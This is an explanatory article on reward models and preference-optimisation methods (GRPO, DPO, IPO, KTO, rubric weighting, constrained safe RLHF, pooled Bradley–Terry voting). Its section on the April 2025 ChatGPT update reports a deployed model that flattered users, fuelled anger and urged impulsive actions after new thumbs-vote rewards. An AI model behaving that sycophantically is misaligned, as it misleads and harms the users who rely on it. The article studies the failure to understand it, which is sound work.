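A common algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), has the judge judge each pair several times. It subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. If three of four attempts are right, each right attempt gets about +0.58 and the wrong one gets −1.73. Training then makes the text of the right attempts more likely and the text of the wrong one less likely.

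This procedure drops the Bradley–Terry model, because the judge outputs a verdict instead of a score gap. Feng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Bradley-Terry Policy Optimization for Generative Preference Modeling*, a paper first released in October 2025, bring it back. Their judge looks at one response at a time, writes its reasoning, and then answers the question "Is this response good?" The team reads off the probability of "Yes" and uses it as the response's strength:

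P(A over B) = p_A / (p_A + p_B)

where p_A and p_B are the probabilities of "Yes" for the two responses. This is the Bradley–Terry formula with log p_A and log p_B as the scores.

The simple logistic loss fails because of the reasoning step. A scorer always gives the same response the same score, but p_A depends on what the judge writes. The dataset has no labels for which line of reasoning is right, so p_A has to be an average over everything the judge might write.

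Suppose the judge reasons about A in one of two equally likely ways. One leads to "Yes" with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.3, while the probability of "Yes" for B is always 0.4. The average for A is 0.6, which gives A a 60% chance of winning and a loss of 0.51 if the annotator picks A. If the developer instead averages the losses from the two lines of reasoning, the result is 0.61.

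In many models with hidden steps, the average of the losses is an upper bound on the true loss, so reducing it is safe. This isn't guaranteed here, because the averages appear in both the numerator and denominator of the fraction. The developer also can't differentiate through the reasoning as if it were a network layer, because the judge samples it one token at a time.

Feng and colleagues work out the gradient of the true loss and estimate it from samples. When the annotator picks A, the update is

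p_B / (p_A + p_B) × (direction that raises log p_A − direction that raises log p_B)

The fraction is the probability that the judge assigns to the wrong pick, 0.4 in the example, so pairs that the judge gets badly wrong receive more weight, as they do in the ordinary logistic loss. To estimate the directions, the team samples four lines of reasoning for each response and weights each by its share of the total "Yes" probability. If the four probabilities are 0.8, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4, the weights are 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2. Four is a small sample, and the estimate becomes exact only as the number of samples grows.

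The table shows accuracy on held-out pairs for reward models built from a Llama model with 3 billion parameters.

| Method | Helpfulness and harmlessness | Instruction following | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scorer | 69.2% | 58.7% | 77.2% |
| Scorer that also reads reasoning written in advance | 69.1% | 59.6% | 78.1% |
| Judge, new method | 70.5% | 61.4% | 81.6% |
| Judge, new method without the weighting fraction | 59.1% | 58.5% | 62.1% |

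The judge's advantage over the scorer is clearest in mathematics. On helpfulness and harmlessness, it is 1.3 points on 1,000 test pairs, which could easily be chance. The weighting fraction seems essential, since removing it made the judge much worse than a scorer on two of the three tests.

Judges trained with plain right-or-wrong rewards did far worse than the new method. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, such a judge scored 53.7% in mathematics, against 85.4% for the new method. A score of 53.7% is close to guessing, which suggests that the training largely failed. The judge had skipped the usual first stage of imitating good examples, which may be one reason, but RM-R1, a published judge that had gone through this stage, scored only 55.0%.

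### Right verdicts with wrong reasons

Right-or-wrong rewards may produce an accurate judge without producing sound reasoning. A judge that guesses between two responses is right half the time, whereas a model that guesses the answer to a mathematics problem is rarely right. Wang and colleagues estimated that 26% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct verdicts came with a flawed critique, compared with 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for a 7-billion-parameter version of RM-R1.

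These figures may be too high, because the team counted a critique as flawed if it didn't match a human annotator's, and a judge can have a good reason that the annotator didn't mention. Gemini 2.5 Pro did the matching, and it was right on 92% of the 49 critiques that the team had labelled by hand.

To improve the reasoning, Wang and colleagues add a bonus to the reward when the judge reaches the correct verdict and its main points match those in the annotator's written critique. Few datasets include such critiques, so a second model learns to predict the bonus for pairs without them. They keep updating this model during training because its predictions become less accurate as the judge's writing changes.

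For the 7-billion-parameter judge, the bonus raised the average over the seven test sets from 61.6% to 63.4%. (The paper gives 64.8% for the full method, but the seven scores it lists average 63.4%.) The judge's 63.4% is still below all three 8-billion-parameter scorers in the comparison. The 32-billion-parameter version reached 73.0%, slightly above the 70-billion-parameter scorer.

Wang and colleagues' second test is more persuasive. They trained one policy with the new judge and another with a judge trained without the bonus, for 100 steps each. Averaged over four AI evaluators, the first policy won 52% of comparisons and the second won 39%. The first policy's answers were also shorter, so a preference for long answers doesn't explain the result. The method slowed each step of the small judge's training by 26% and each step of the large judge's by 17%.

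For a reward model of around 8 billion parameters, a scorer still seems the safer choice, at least outside mathematics. A judge becomes more attractive with a larger model, or when people need to read the reasons for a verdict, although those reasons may not accurately explain why the response won.

### Fitting preferences directly into the policy

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to train a policy on preference pairs without a scorer or a judge. Their method, DPO, starts from the earlier formula for the best KL-penalised policy, now with its scaling factor Z(x) written out:

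π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · e^(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Here Z(x) is the sum of π₀(y | x) · e^(r(x, y) / β) over all possible responses, which makes the probabilities add up to one. For any policy, the objective equals β · log Z(x) minus β times the KL divergence between that policy and the formula above. The first term is the same for every policy, and the divergence is smallest, at zero, when the policy matches the formula, so the formula gives the best policy.

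Normally a developer has the reward and looks for the policy. DPO runs the formula in reverse. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(x, y) = β · log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ) + β · log Z(x)

Any policy therefore implies a reward for which it would be the best policy. Nobody can compute Z(x), because it is a sum over every possible response, but it is the same for all responses to one prompt. It cancels when we subtract the score of B from the score of A:

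gap = β · log( π(A | x) / π₀(A | x) ) − β · log( π(B | x) / π₀(B | x) )

The Bradley–Terry model depends only on this gap. If the annotator picked A, the loss is still −log σ(gap), but training now adjusts the policy's probabilities instead of a separate network's scores.

Suppose β is 0.1. The policy begins as a copy of the starting model, so the gap is 0 and the loss is 0.69. After some training, the natural log-probability of A has risen by 2 and that of B has fallen by 1, which makes A about 7.4 times as likely as before and B about 0.37 times as likely. The implied scores are 0.2 and −0.1, so the gap is 0.3. The predicted chance that a person picks A is 57%, and the loss is 0.55.

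The policy has changed a lot for a modest change in the prediction. A prediction of 90% would need a gap of 2.2, which corresponds to a difference of 22 nats and multiplies the odds of A against B by more than three billion.

The loss also depends only on the difference between the two changes. If A had become 1 nat less likely and B 4 nats less likely, the gap would still be 0.3. The lost probability would have moved to other responses, which the annotator never saw.

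In tests with models of up to 6 billion parameters, Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO matched or beat standard reinforcement learning at controlling sentiment, summarising text and answering single questions. DPO is also much simpler to run, because the policy doesn't have to generate responses during training. *OffSeeker* (2026) uses DPO for this reason to train research agents, whose attempts at a task are expensive to generate. A language model scored several finished attempts at each task, and the team paired the two best with the two worst, which gave about 21,000 pairs.

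DPO skips the separate reward model, so developers can't test one before training the policy, though the finished policy implies a score for any response. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) also points out that a lower DPO loss doesn't guarantee a higher expected reward.

DPO also learns only from the responses in its dataset. Raheja and Pochhi summarise theoretical work showing that, to be sure of finding the best policy, DPO needs data that covers the responses of every policy it might reach. Reinforcement learning needs coverage only of the best policy's responses, because it tries new responses during training. One compromise is to repeatedly generate new responses with the current policy, collect preferences between them and run DPO again.

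### When unanimous picks overwhelm the KL penalty

The logistic loss has no finite best reward gap for a unanimous pair, so DPO drives the probability of the rejected response towards zero, whatever the value of β. Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) point out in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that annotators are often unanimous by chance. If 80% of people would pick A, three annotators will all pick A about half the time, and a pair with only one label is always unanimous. Ordinary reward models suffer less from this because, in practice, their training stops before the gaps grow very large.

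Azar and colleagues propose identity preference optimisation (IPO), in which the policy maximises the probability that its responses win instead of the log-odds. A win probability can't exceed 1, so the KL penalty keeps its force. *Generalized Preference Optimization* (2024) writes the resulting loss as

loss = (gap − 1)²

with the same gap as in DPO. For the pair above, the loss is (0.3 − 1)², or 0.49. Training raises the gap until it reaches 1 and pushes it back down if it goes further. A gap of 1 corresponds to a difference of 10 nats at β = 0.1 and 1 nat at β = 1, so β again limits how far the policy can move.

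The squared loss penalizes large gaps between the scores of preferred and rejected responses. This is a drawback when training a separate reward model, but it is useful when fitting the policy directly to preferences because it stops the policy from drifting too far from the reference policy.

Agarwal, Dann and Marinov (2025), in *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL*, give a theoretical reason to prefer the squared loss. They prove a bound on how far the trained policy can be from the best achievable one, and the bound is tighter when the loss curves more sharply around its minimum. The squared loss has constant curvature, while the curvature of the logistic loss is P(1 − P), where P is the predicted probability of the pick, so it almost vanishes when predictions are confident. The proof assumes that the dataset covers the best policy's responses and that the preference model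 behind the loss is correct. For the squared loss, that model has pick probabilities rising linearly with the score gap, which they acknowledge is less realistic than Bradley–Terry.

They tested the two losses by training a model with 770 million parameters to summarise Reddit posts. Gemini 1.0 Ultra compared the summaries to those of the starting model. Both losses improved the summaries at a similar rate at first. With the logistic loss (DPO), quality peaked after about 2,000 steps and then collapsed, while with the squared loss (IPO) it stayed near its peak. By the end, the average difference between the log ratios was about 73 nats with DPO and 4.7 with IPO. At the β of 0.1 that DPO used, 73 nats corresponds to a predicted preference of 99.9%.

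Both losses made the picked and the rejected responses less likely, as in the example where A fell by 1 nat and B by 4. The fall in the picked responses was mild with the squared loss and severe with the logistic loss. This fits the theory, but the experiment used only one task, one small model and one AI evaluator. A developer who saved the DPO model at its peak would have avoided the collapse, so the experiment supports stopping early at least as much as it supports changing the loss.

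### When DPO and reward-model training agree

Azar and colleagues prove that if the Bradley–Terry model holds exactly, DPO and KL-penalised training on a reward model have the same best policy. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, argue that this requires a further condition. For every pair in which people prefer A, the starting model must satisfy

log π₀(A | x) − log π₀(B | x) > −(true score gap) / β

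In other words, the starting model must not favour the rejected response too strongly.

The two results are compatible, though they seem to contradict each other. Suppose β = 0.1, the true gap is 2, and the starting model favours B by 30 nats. The condition fails, because 30 is more than 2 / 0.1 = 20. The best KL-penalised policy moves 20 nats towards A and still favours B by 10. DPO's loss, averaged over many people who follow the Bradley–Terry model, is lowest when the log ratios differ by 20 nats, which gives the same policy. The two methods therefore share a best policy even when the condition fails, and the condition only determines whether that policy makes A more likely than B.

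The paper is still useful as a warning that a policy can steadily reduce the DPO loss while giving the rejected response a higher probability than the picked one. This isn't always a fault, since a long answer usually has a much lower probability than a short one because its probability is a product over more words. Yang and colleagues propose adding a constraint that pushes the policy to make the picked response more likely than the rejected one, which is hard to satisfy when the picked response is much longer.

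In practice, the methods give different results for other reasons. With one label per pair, every pair looks unanimous, so DPO doesn't stop at 20 nats. A separate reward model may also be better than DPO at judging responses that nobody compared. Yang et al. cite Lin et al. (2024), who found that the scores implied by a DPO policy generalise significantly worse to unfamiliar data than those of a separate reward model.

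### Learning from good and bad labels

DPO and IPO need pairs of responses, but a thumbs-up or thumbs-down applies to a single response. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu et al., 2024) introduces a loss for such labels. The name stands for Kahneman–Tversky optimisation, after the psychologists who developed prospect theory. In this theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point, and weigh losses more heavily than equal gains.

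Write u for the log ratio log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ) and z for the reference point, which is an estimate of the KL divergence between the current policy and the starting model. The losses are

- for a good response: w_good · (1 − σ(β(u − z)))
- for a bad response: w_bad · (1 − σ(β(z − u)))

Suppose β is 0.1, z is 1 and both weights are 1. A good response that has become 2 nats more likely has a loss of 0.475, and a bad one that has become 1 nat less likely has a loss of 0.450. A response's loss can't exceed its weight, which limits the influence of wrong labels. *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (2026) builds on this loss to train models that write code.

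Ethayarajh and colleagues split preference pairs into separate good and bad examples and found that KTO matched or beat DPO on models with 1 to 30 billion parameters. KTO also matched DPO with up to 90% fewer good examples. In an earlier comparison in the paper, a reinforcement learning loss with fixed rewards of +1 and −1 did as well as DPO on every model except the largest. However, for models of up to 7 billion parameters, none of the methods in that comparison improved much on imitating good answers, so the results for those models are weak evidence about which loss is best.

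KTO's use of loss aversion is only weakly linked to evidence about people. In Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's 1992 experiments, the median participant weighed losses 2.25 times as heavily as gains, but the experiments used gambles for money, and the figure varied between participants. KTO instead applies loss aversion to a log ratio, which people reading a chatbot's answer don't experience as a gain or a loss.

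In KTO, Ethayarajh and colleagues replaced the figure of 2.25 with the two weights, which the developer sets. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), both are 1 by default. The two curves are then mirror images, so the default contains no loss aversion. *SLIME* (2026) describes the weights as a way to handle unbalanced data. If a dataset has ten bad examples for every good one, a developer might set w_good to 10, which is the opposite of loss aversion.

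KTO's main advantage is that it can use labels that other methods can't. Its weights are best treated as settings to tune on held-out data, and they don't correct for users choosing when to vote.

### What developers use

Developers have published work on all the main sources of reward, although their research papers reveal more about the methods a company is studying than about how it trained a released model. Wang and colleagues at Alibaba wrote in January 2026 that reinforcement learning on preference labels had become the mainstream way to train written judges. Feng and colleagues, most of whom work at Meta, still call Bradley–Terry the most common model of preferences, and in their tests plain scorers beat judges trained the mainstream way. Raheja and Pochhi write that scorers combined with reinforcement learning underlie GPT-4 and Claude, but they are independent researchers who don't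 speak for either developer.

Some of the Meta researchers also published a paper in 2025 on reinforcement learning with rubrics, which are written lists of criteria for a good answer. A rubric breaks one broad judgement into several narrower ones, and the developer must decide how much each counts.

Training on mathematics and code often requires no preference model, because a program can check the answer or run the code. Feng and colleagues cite DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model released in 2025, as an example of training on such checks. Scorers and judges are still needed for tasks like comforting a friend who has lost a job, where no program can check whether the answer is good.

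## Weighing several goals against each other

Any rule that combines several goals into one score sets an exchange rate between them, which is how much gain on one goal makes up for a loss on another. A reward model that scores answers on helpfulness, safety, truth and brevity has such rates even if nobody chose them. These rates are easiest to see in a system that can make only two kinds of error.

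### Two kinds of error in a filter

Suppose a website uses a model to remove harmful posts. A strict version misses 10 harmful posts and wrongly removes 40 harmless ones, while a lenient version misses 20 and wrongly removes 10. If the site's manager is indifferent between the two, she treats a miss as three times as bad as a wrongful removal, because the strict version makes 10 fewer misses but 30 more wrongful removals. Someone who counts all errors equally would prefer the lenient version, which makes 30 errors instead of 50.

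The exchange rate also determines when to remove a post. If a post is harmful with probability p, the expected loss, measured in wrongful removals, is 3p for leaving it up and 1 − p for taking it down. Removal is better when 3p > 1 − p, or when p is above 25%. If both errors were equally bad, the threshold would be 50%. Plain accuracy counts both errors equally, so a developer who optimises for it has chosen the 50% threshold, perhaps without realising it.

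### Finding the exchange rate from comparisons

Most people would struggle to say how many times worse a miss is than a false alarm, but they may be able to say which of two filters they prefer. In *Performance Metric Elicitation from Pairwise Classifier Comparisons*, Hiranandani, Boodaghians and colleagues (2019) use such preferences to work out the relative weights of the two errors, a problem they call metric elicitation.

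The method starts from a model that gives each case a probability, such as the chance that a post is harmful. Each threshold on that probability gives a different filter. If someone weighs misses against wrongful removals at a fixed rate, the filters get better for her as the threshold approaches her ideal one and worse after it. She compares neighbouring filters at five evenly spaced thresholds, such as 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100%. Her four answers show whether her ideal threshold lies in the lower, middle or upper half of the range, and the next round divides that half in the same way. After five rounds, or 20 comparisons, the range is about 3 percentage points wide. If her ideal threshold is t, she considers a miss (1 − t) / t times as bad as a wrongful removal, or three times as bad when t is 25%.

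Each further round doubles the precision, and Hiranandani and colleagues prove that no method can reduce the number of comparisons by more than a constant factor. They also prove that if a person answers wrongly only when two filters differ in value by less than e, the error in the recovered weights grows at most with the square root of e. This assumption is more optimistic than the Bradley–Terry model's, because it rules out careless answers to easy questions. Their own tests used simulated people.

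In the first test with real people, Ali, Upadhyay and colleagues (*Metric Elicitation; Moving from Theory to Practice*, 2022) showed ten participants pairs of cancer-diagnosis systems, with the number of correct and incorrect results per 100 patients. The recovered weights imply that participants treated a missed cancer as between 1.8 and 31 times as bad as a false alarm. The highest figure is very imprecise, since the final search range fits any ratio from about 20 to 63. When the threshold is near zero, small errors in it produce large errors in the ratio.

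Each participant then compared 15 random pairs of systems. The recovered weights predicted 73–100% of each person's choices, and at least 87% for nine of the ten people. These figures are less impressive than they sound, because in about half of such random pairs one system makes fewer errors of both kinds, so any sensible weights predict the choice. By my arithmetic, in about 80% of the pairs, plain accuracy would favor the same system as someone who weighs misses six times as heavily as the other kind of error. Ali and colleagues acknowledge that they had no baseline.

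In the interviews, all ten participants said that missing a cancer was worse than a false alarm, but none could say with full confidence how much worse. *Classification Performance Metric Elicitation and Its Applications* (Hiranandani, 2021), a thesis that describes the same study more fully, reports that people also took longer when two systems were close, which fits the assumption that mistakes occur mainly on close pairs. The thesis extends the method to more than two categories, to fairness between groups, and to errors whose harm doesn't rise in proportion to their number, such as when the twentieth miss is worse than the first.

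### Fixed weights, and why equal ones aren't equal

A reward model trained on judgments of which response is better overall also makes trade-offs between goals, but they are implicit in the network's parameters. *Auto-Rubric* (2025) contrasts these implicit trade-offs with written criteria, which people can read and edit. A developer can still estimate the trade-offs by editing responses and measuring how the score changes. If adding a factual error lowers the score by 2 and adding a useful detail raises it by 0.5, five such details outweigh one error.

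The alternative is to score each goal separately and combine the scores by an explicit rule. Suppose one response scores 4 for helpfulness and −2 for safety, and another scores 1 for both. The table shows the results of applying four rules to these scores.

| Rule | Response scoring (4, −2) | Response scoring (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 2 | 2 |
| Sum with safety counted three times | −2 | 4 |
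| Helpfulness, if safety is at least 0 | Rejected | 1 |
| Sum of log-sigmoids | −2.15 | −0.63 |

Fixed weights are the simplest rule, and rubrics often use them. *MBABench-2.0* (2026), a test of AI agents that build financial spreadsheets, has 129 criteria. When all of them apply, the accuracy of the final calculation has 10.36% of the weight and the file extension 0.08%, so a wrong final figure lowers the score about 130 times as much as a wrong file type. Developers who don't want to choose such numbers usually weight all criteria equally. *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) gives an example where equal weighting fails. An answer that gets the capital of France wrong but has a heading and a friendly closing scores higher than one that correctly names Paris.

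Equal weights may not give criteria equal influence. In many rubric systems, a language model judges whether a response meets each criterion, and the score is the log-odds that it answers "Yes". Suppose the score is 15 for responses that contain a table and −15 for those that don't, but only 2 for responses with a warm tone and −3 for those without. Adding a table then raises the score by 30 and adding a warm tone raises it by 5, so with equal weights the table counts six times as much. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, call this difference a criterion's gain. A criterion's influence is its weight multiplied by its gain. With one judge and dataset, the gains had a mean of 22.0 and a standard deviation of 9.3, so at equal weights a criterion one standard deviation above the mean had about two and a half times the influence of one a standard deviation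 below.

Fan and colleagues rescaled every criterion to the same gain, using the true labels for which criteria each response met, and the rankings got worse. The share of groups ranked entirely correctly fell from 75.3% to 70.3%. One reason is that when a criterion has a small gain, the judge often can hardly tell whether a response meets it, and dividing by that gain amplifies the noise. They do better by capping how far any one criterion can separate two responses. But they define the correct order by the number of criteria met, so the experiment tests whether a method weights criteria equally, which may not be what people want.

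When separate reward models score helpfulness and safety, the units of each score depend on the loss function and on how consistently annotators chose. Weighting the two equally therefore has no clear meaning until the developer puts both scores on a common scale.

### Weights that depend on the prompt

Brevity matters more in a reply to "What time is it in Tokyo?" than in a guide to filing taxes, so some developers let the weights vary by prompt. For *Focal Reward* (2026), GPT-4o assigned weights that summed to one, based on each training question and its rubric. Some training versions kept these weights fixed, and others adjusted them during training. *Not All Criteria Matter* tries to estimate weights from the prompt and the criteria so that the resulting ranking agrees with people's preferences.

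Setting weights separately for each prompt avoids the unreasonable assumption that goals should trade off at the same rate for every question. It also makes the rates harder to check, because there are as many sets of weights as prompts and a language model may have chosen them all. A developer could at least sample a few dozen sets and ask people whether the implied trade-offs seem right.

### Constraints

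Some goals look more like limits than like things to trade. *Safe RLHF* (2023) trains a reward model r for helpfulness and a separate cost model c for harm, using separate judgements of each. The policy then maximises the average reward while keeping the average cost at or below a limit d. To train it, the developer turns the limit into a penalty and maximises the average of

r(x, y) − λ · (c(x, y) − d)

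where λ rises while the measured cost is above the limit and falls while it is below. The exchange rate hasn't gone away. If training settles at λ = 2, a response needs two extra points of helpfulness to make up for one point of harm. The developer chooses the limit and training finds the rate that goes with it.

A limit also needs a scale with a meaningful zero, which comparisons can't supply. Annotators therefore label each response as safe or unsafe, in addition to choosing the safer of two. *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) describes a loss for the cost model that adds a term −log σ(s · c) for each response, where c is the predicted cost and s is 1 if the response is unsafe and −1 if it is safe. This term pushes the costs of unsafe responses above zero and those of safe responses below it.

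The main weakness is that the limit applies to the average cost. Suppose 90% of responses have a cost of −1 and 10% have a cost of 5. The average is −0.4, which meets a limit of zero, although one response in ten is unsafe. *Safe RLHF* uses the average because it is hard to guarantee safety for every response. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) distinguishes this condition from a stricter one, which requires each response to have a cost of at most zero.

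A trained model may exceed even a limit on its average cost. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) notes that *Safe RLHF* doesn't formally guarantee that the trained model meets its limit, and proposes a version that guarantees this with high probability. This guarantee covers only the cost model's scores, not harms that the cost model fails to recognise. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the language model unchanged and applies the trade-off during text generation, which should make the rate easier to change later.

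### Diminishing returns

A transform can make each extra point on a goal worth less than the one before. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) subtracts a reference score from each reward and takes log σ of the result. For a response that scores (4, −2) after this subtraction, log σ(4) is −0.02 and log σ(−2) is −2.13, so the sum is −2.15. For a response that scores (1, 1), each term is −0.31 and the sum is −0.63. Both responses have a plain sum of 2, but the balanced one ranks higher after the transform.

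If the reference is the score of a typical response to the same prompt, σ(r − reference) is the chance, under the Bradley–Terry model, that a person prefers the new response on that goal. Adding the logarithms of these chances is equivalent to multiplying the chances, which gives the probability that the new response is preferred on both goals if the two are independent. That probability is 12% for the lopsided response and 53% for the balanced one.

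The relative weight of each goal now depends on a response's current scores. The slope of log σ(r) is σ(−r), which is 0.018 at 4 and 0.88 at −2. For the lopsided response, a small gain in safety therefore counts about 49 times as much as an equal gain in helpfulness. For the balanced response, the two count equally. This weighting suits goals that a response should meet reasonably well, and it discourages a policy from accumulating reward on whichever goal is easiest.

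The log-sigmoid transform works only with a sensible reference. If both references were 10 points higher, the scores would be (−6, −12) and (−9, −9), and the transformed sums would differ by only 0.002. If the references are too low, the transform flattens out before the policy has learned much. In an experiment on helpfulness, subtracting the reference and applying the log-sigmoid improved alignment only when combined. Subtracting a reference for the same prompt also removes the arbitrary constant that comparisons leave in each prompt's scores.

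### Who sets the weights

When annotators pick the better response overall, they decide how much weight each goal gets, guided by their instructions. Ouyang and colleagues changed those instructions between training and evaluation. If each goal is scored separately, the developer sets the weights. If a rubric is used, the person who writes it sets them.

Rubric writers don't always weigh criteria as other people would. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) compared experts' weights with a five-person panel's ratings of how necessary each criterion was. The average agreement in ordering was weak, at 0.195. It was negative in 10 of the 48 rubrics that allowed a comparison, meaning those experts tended to give more weight to criteria the panel rated less necessary.

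If a rubric lists criteria without weights, the judge has to choose the weights. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (Pan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two answers to someone asking how to get to campus. One names two options and their cost, while the other is short and picks a single option. Each meets two of the four criteria, so either can win, depending on the weights.

In a test of language model judges, six open models compared pairs of responses using exact results for five criteria, with explicit instructions to leave a pair undecided if each response was better on something. The models handled every clear case correctly but named a winner in 9–81% of the 1,345 conflicts. Whenever a model chose the same response in both presentation orders, it had followed the majority of the criteria, which the instructions forbade. Turning on reasoning nearly eliminated the problem in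 the models tested, with 2 violations in 9,720 judgements. However, reasoning can't replace missing instructions about how much each criterion should count. Without instructions for settling conflicts, GPT-6.1-sol, a frontier reasoning model, named a winner in 176 of 400 cases and gave no reason for its trade-off in 119 of those.

### Do picks reveal the weights people hold?

If annotators rate responses on each goal and also pick the better response overall, a developer can infer how much weight they give each goal. Suppose an annotator rates response A one point better for helpfulness and response B half a point better for truthfulness, with no difference in harmlessness. If she picks A overall, her weight on helpfulness must be more than half her weight on truthfulness. Each pick of this kind narrows the range of weights she could be using.

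Pan and colleagues did this for 80 annotators in MultiPref, who had rated responses on helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness. They used up to four conflicting pairs from each person, and for 78 of the 80, some set of weights fitted all of that person's choices. This is a weak test of consistency because there were only 180 pairs in total, just over two per person. The recovered ranges of weights gave a prediction for 110 later conflicting pairs, and when the annotator had a clear overall preference, the prediction was wrong 15% of the time. When one response was at least as good on every goal and better on one, the error was 0.7%.

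The choice of weights often doesn't change which response wins. In 78% of 30,425 comparisons in HUMAINE, a dataset with four human-judged criteria, one response was at least as good on all four and better on at least one, so any positive weights would favor it. This may partly be a halo effect, in which someone who likes a response rates it higher on every criterion. If so, the ratings result from the overall preference and are weak evidence of what caused it.

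People can also disagree because they rate responses differently on the individual goals, even if they weigh the goals the same way. When Pan and colleagues replaced an annotator's ratings of each goal with the average of three other people's, the share of wrong predictions rose from 0.6% to 28.8%. For every pair in that comparison, one response was at least as good as the other on all goals, so no choice of weights could have fixed the errors.

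The recovered weights predict later picks, but none of this evidence shows whether they match the weights people would state. Participants in the cancer study were asked for a number and couldn't confidently give one, and Ali and colleagues recommend that future studies collect a guess to compare with the recovered weights. The rubric study compared experts' weights with other people's ratings. A proper test would collect stated weights and picks or ratings from the same people.

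I suspect the weights implied by people's overall picks would often differ from the weights they state. Overall picks reflect preferences people wouldn't defend, such as a liking for longer answers. A statement like "safety matters twice as much" also means little until someone defines a unit of safety. It seems better to ask about concrete trades, such as how many needless refusals a person would accept to prevent one dangerous answer.

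A developer can also give each weight a range instead of a single number. For HUMAINE, Pan and colleagues allowed each of the four criteria a weight between 20% and 40%. A response that is better on three criteria and worse on one wins under any weights in that range, because the three carry at least 60%. This settled another 756 comparisons, with an error of 3.9% where people had a clear overall preference, compared with 0.9% for the pairs that needed no weights. When safety could carry up to 55%, a pair stayed undecided if the apparent winner was worse only on safety, which makes such pairs good ones to send to a person.

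### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that flattered users, an example of the trade-offs between goals shifting in a real product. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company trains ChatGPT on several reward signals at once, and their relative weights shape the result. The update combined changes involving user feedback, memory and fresher data, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes.

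OpenAI finished releasing the update on April 25. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. In response, the company changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday, April 27, and began restoring the previous version the next day.

Its explanation is that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Simple arithmetic shows how this can happen. Suppose a flattering answer scores 0.3 lower than an honest one on the main signal and 1 point higher on two new signals. If each new signal has a weight of 0.2, adding either one leaves the honest answer ahead by 0.1. Adding both puts the flattering answer ahead by 0.1. The weight on the main signal never changed, but its influence on the choice did. (The numbers are invented, and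 OpenAI hasn't published the real weights.)

OpenAI's checks before release missed the problem. They included no test for sycophancy, the other evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company released it anyway. The user trial was a poor safeguard because its measures included thumbs votes, which would reward agreeable answers in the trial if they did so in training.

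The episode supports testing a new signal together with everything else that will ship, and against a measure that doesn't share its bias. It can't show that the thumbs votes caused the sycophancy, because several things changed at once and OpenAI says that memory can also make sycophancy worse in some cases. OpenAI also described its account as an early assessment, and it published no figures or comparison with a model trained without the votes. The episode doesn't show that thumbs votes are useless either, since OpenAI still considers a thumbs-down a good sign that something went wrong. To separate the causes, someone would have to train the same model without the votes and with them at several weights, and measure sycophancy each time.

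## When people disagree and one score must serve them all

A pooled model is one reward model fitted to many people's judgements as if they came from a single person. If the people share tastes and differ only through careless errors, pooling averages out their errors. If they want different things, the model has to favour some people's preferences over others'. The Bradley–Terry loss sets a rule for doing this, though few developers choose such a rule deliberately.

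### The voting rule inside the loss

Suppose 55% of people rank three responses in the order A, B, C, and the other 45% rank them B, C, A. The same majority prefers A to both B and C. But if a developer collects many comparisons of all three pairs and fits a pooled Bradley–Terry model, B gets the highest score.

This happens because the fit ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule that ranks an option by how often it beats a randomly drawn alternative.

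| Response | Beats A | Beats B | Beats C | Borda share | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 55% | 55% | 0.55 | 0 |
| B | 45% | – | 100% | 0.725 | 0.53 |
| C | 45% | 0% | – | 0.225 | −0.99 |

Halpern and colleagues give a short proof in their survey. Take the average logistic loss over all pairs, differentiate it with respect to the score of one response y, and set the result to zero. This leaves

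average over z of P(y over z) = average over z of σ(r(y) − r(z))

where P(y over z) is the share of people who pick y over z, and z is drawn from the responses used in the comparisons. (The average includes y itself, counted as a tie.) The left side is y's Borda share. The right side depends on y only through its score, and it rises as the score rises. A response with a higher Borda share must therefore have a higher score.

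In the example, the fitted model predicts that 63% of people prefer B to A and 82% prefer B to C. The true figures are 45% and 100%, so both predictions are wrong, but their average matches the true average of 72.5%.

The equation goes back to Zermelo's work on tournaments, and *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) restated the theorem for RLHF. The theorem assumes that the developer knows the population's pick rate for every pair, draws both responses in a pair independently from the same distribution, and can give each response any score. Real datasets and networks don't meet these conditions, so the theorem describes the tendency of a pooled fit, which a trained model may not follow exactly.

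Policy training can magnify the result. Most people prefer A, but if the starting model is equally likely to produce A or B, the best KL-penalised policy makes B 1.7 times as likely as A at β = 1 and about 200 times as likely at β = 0.1.

According to Halpern and colleagues, many prominent developers take a majority vote on each pair before training. This changes the rule to Copeland's, which ranks responses by how many rivals they beat by majority. A beats two rivals, B beats one and C beats none, so A now wins. The drawback is that a 55% majority and a unanimous one produce the same label.

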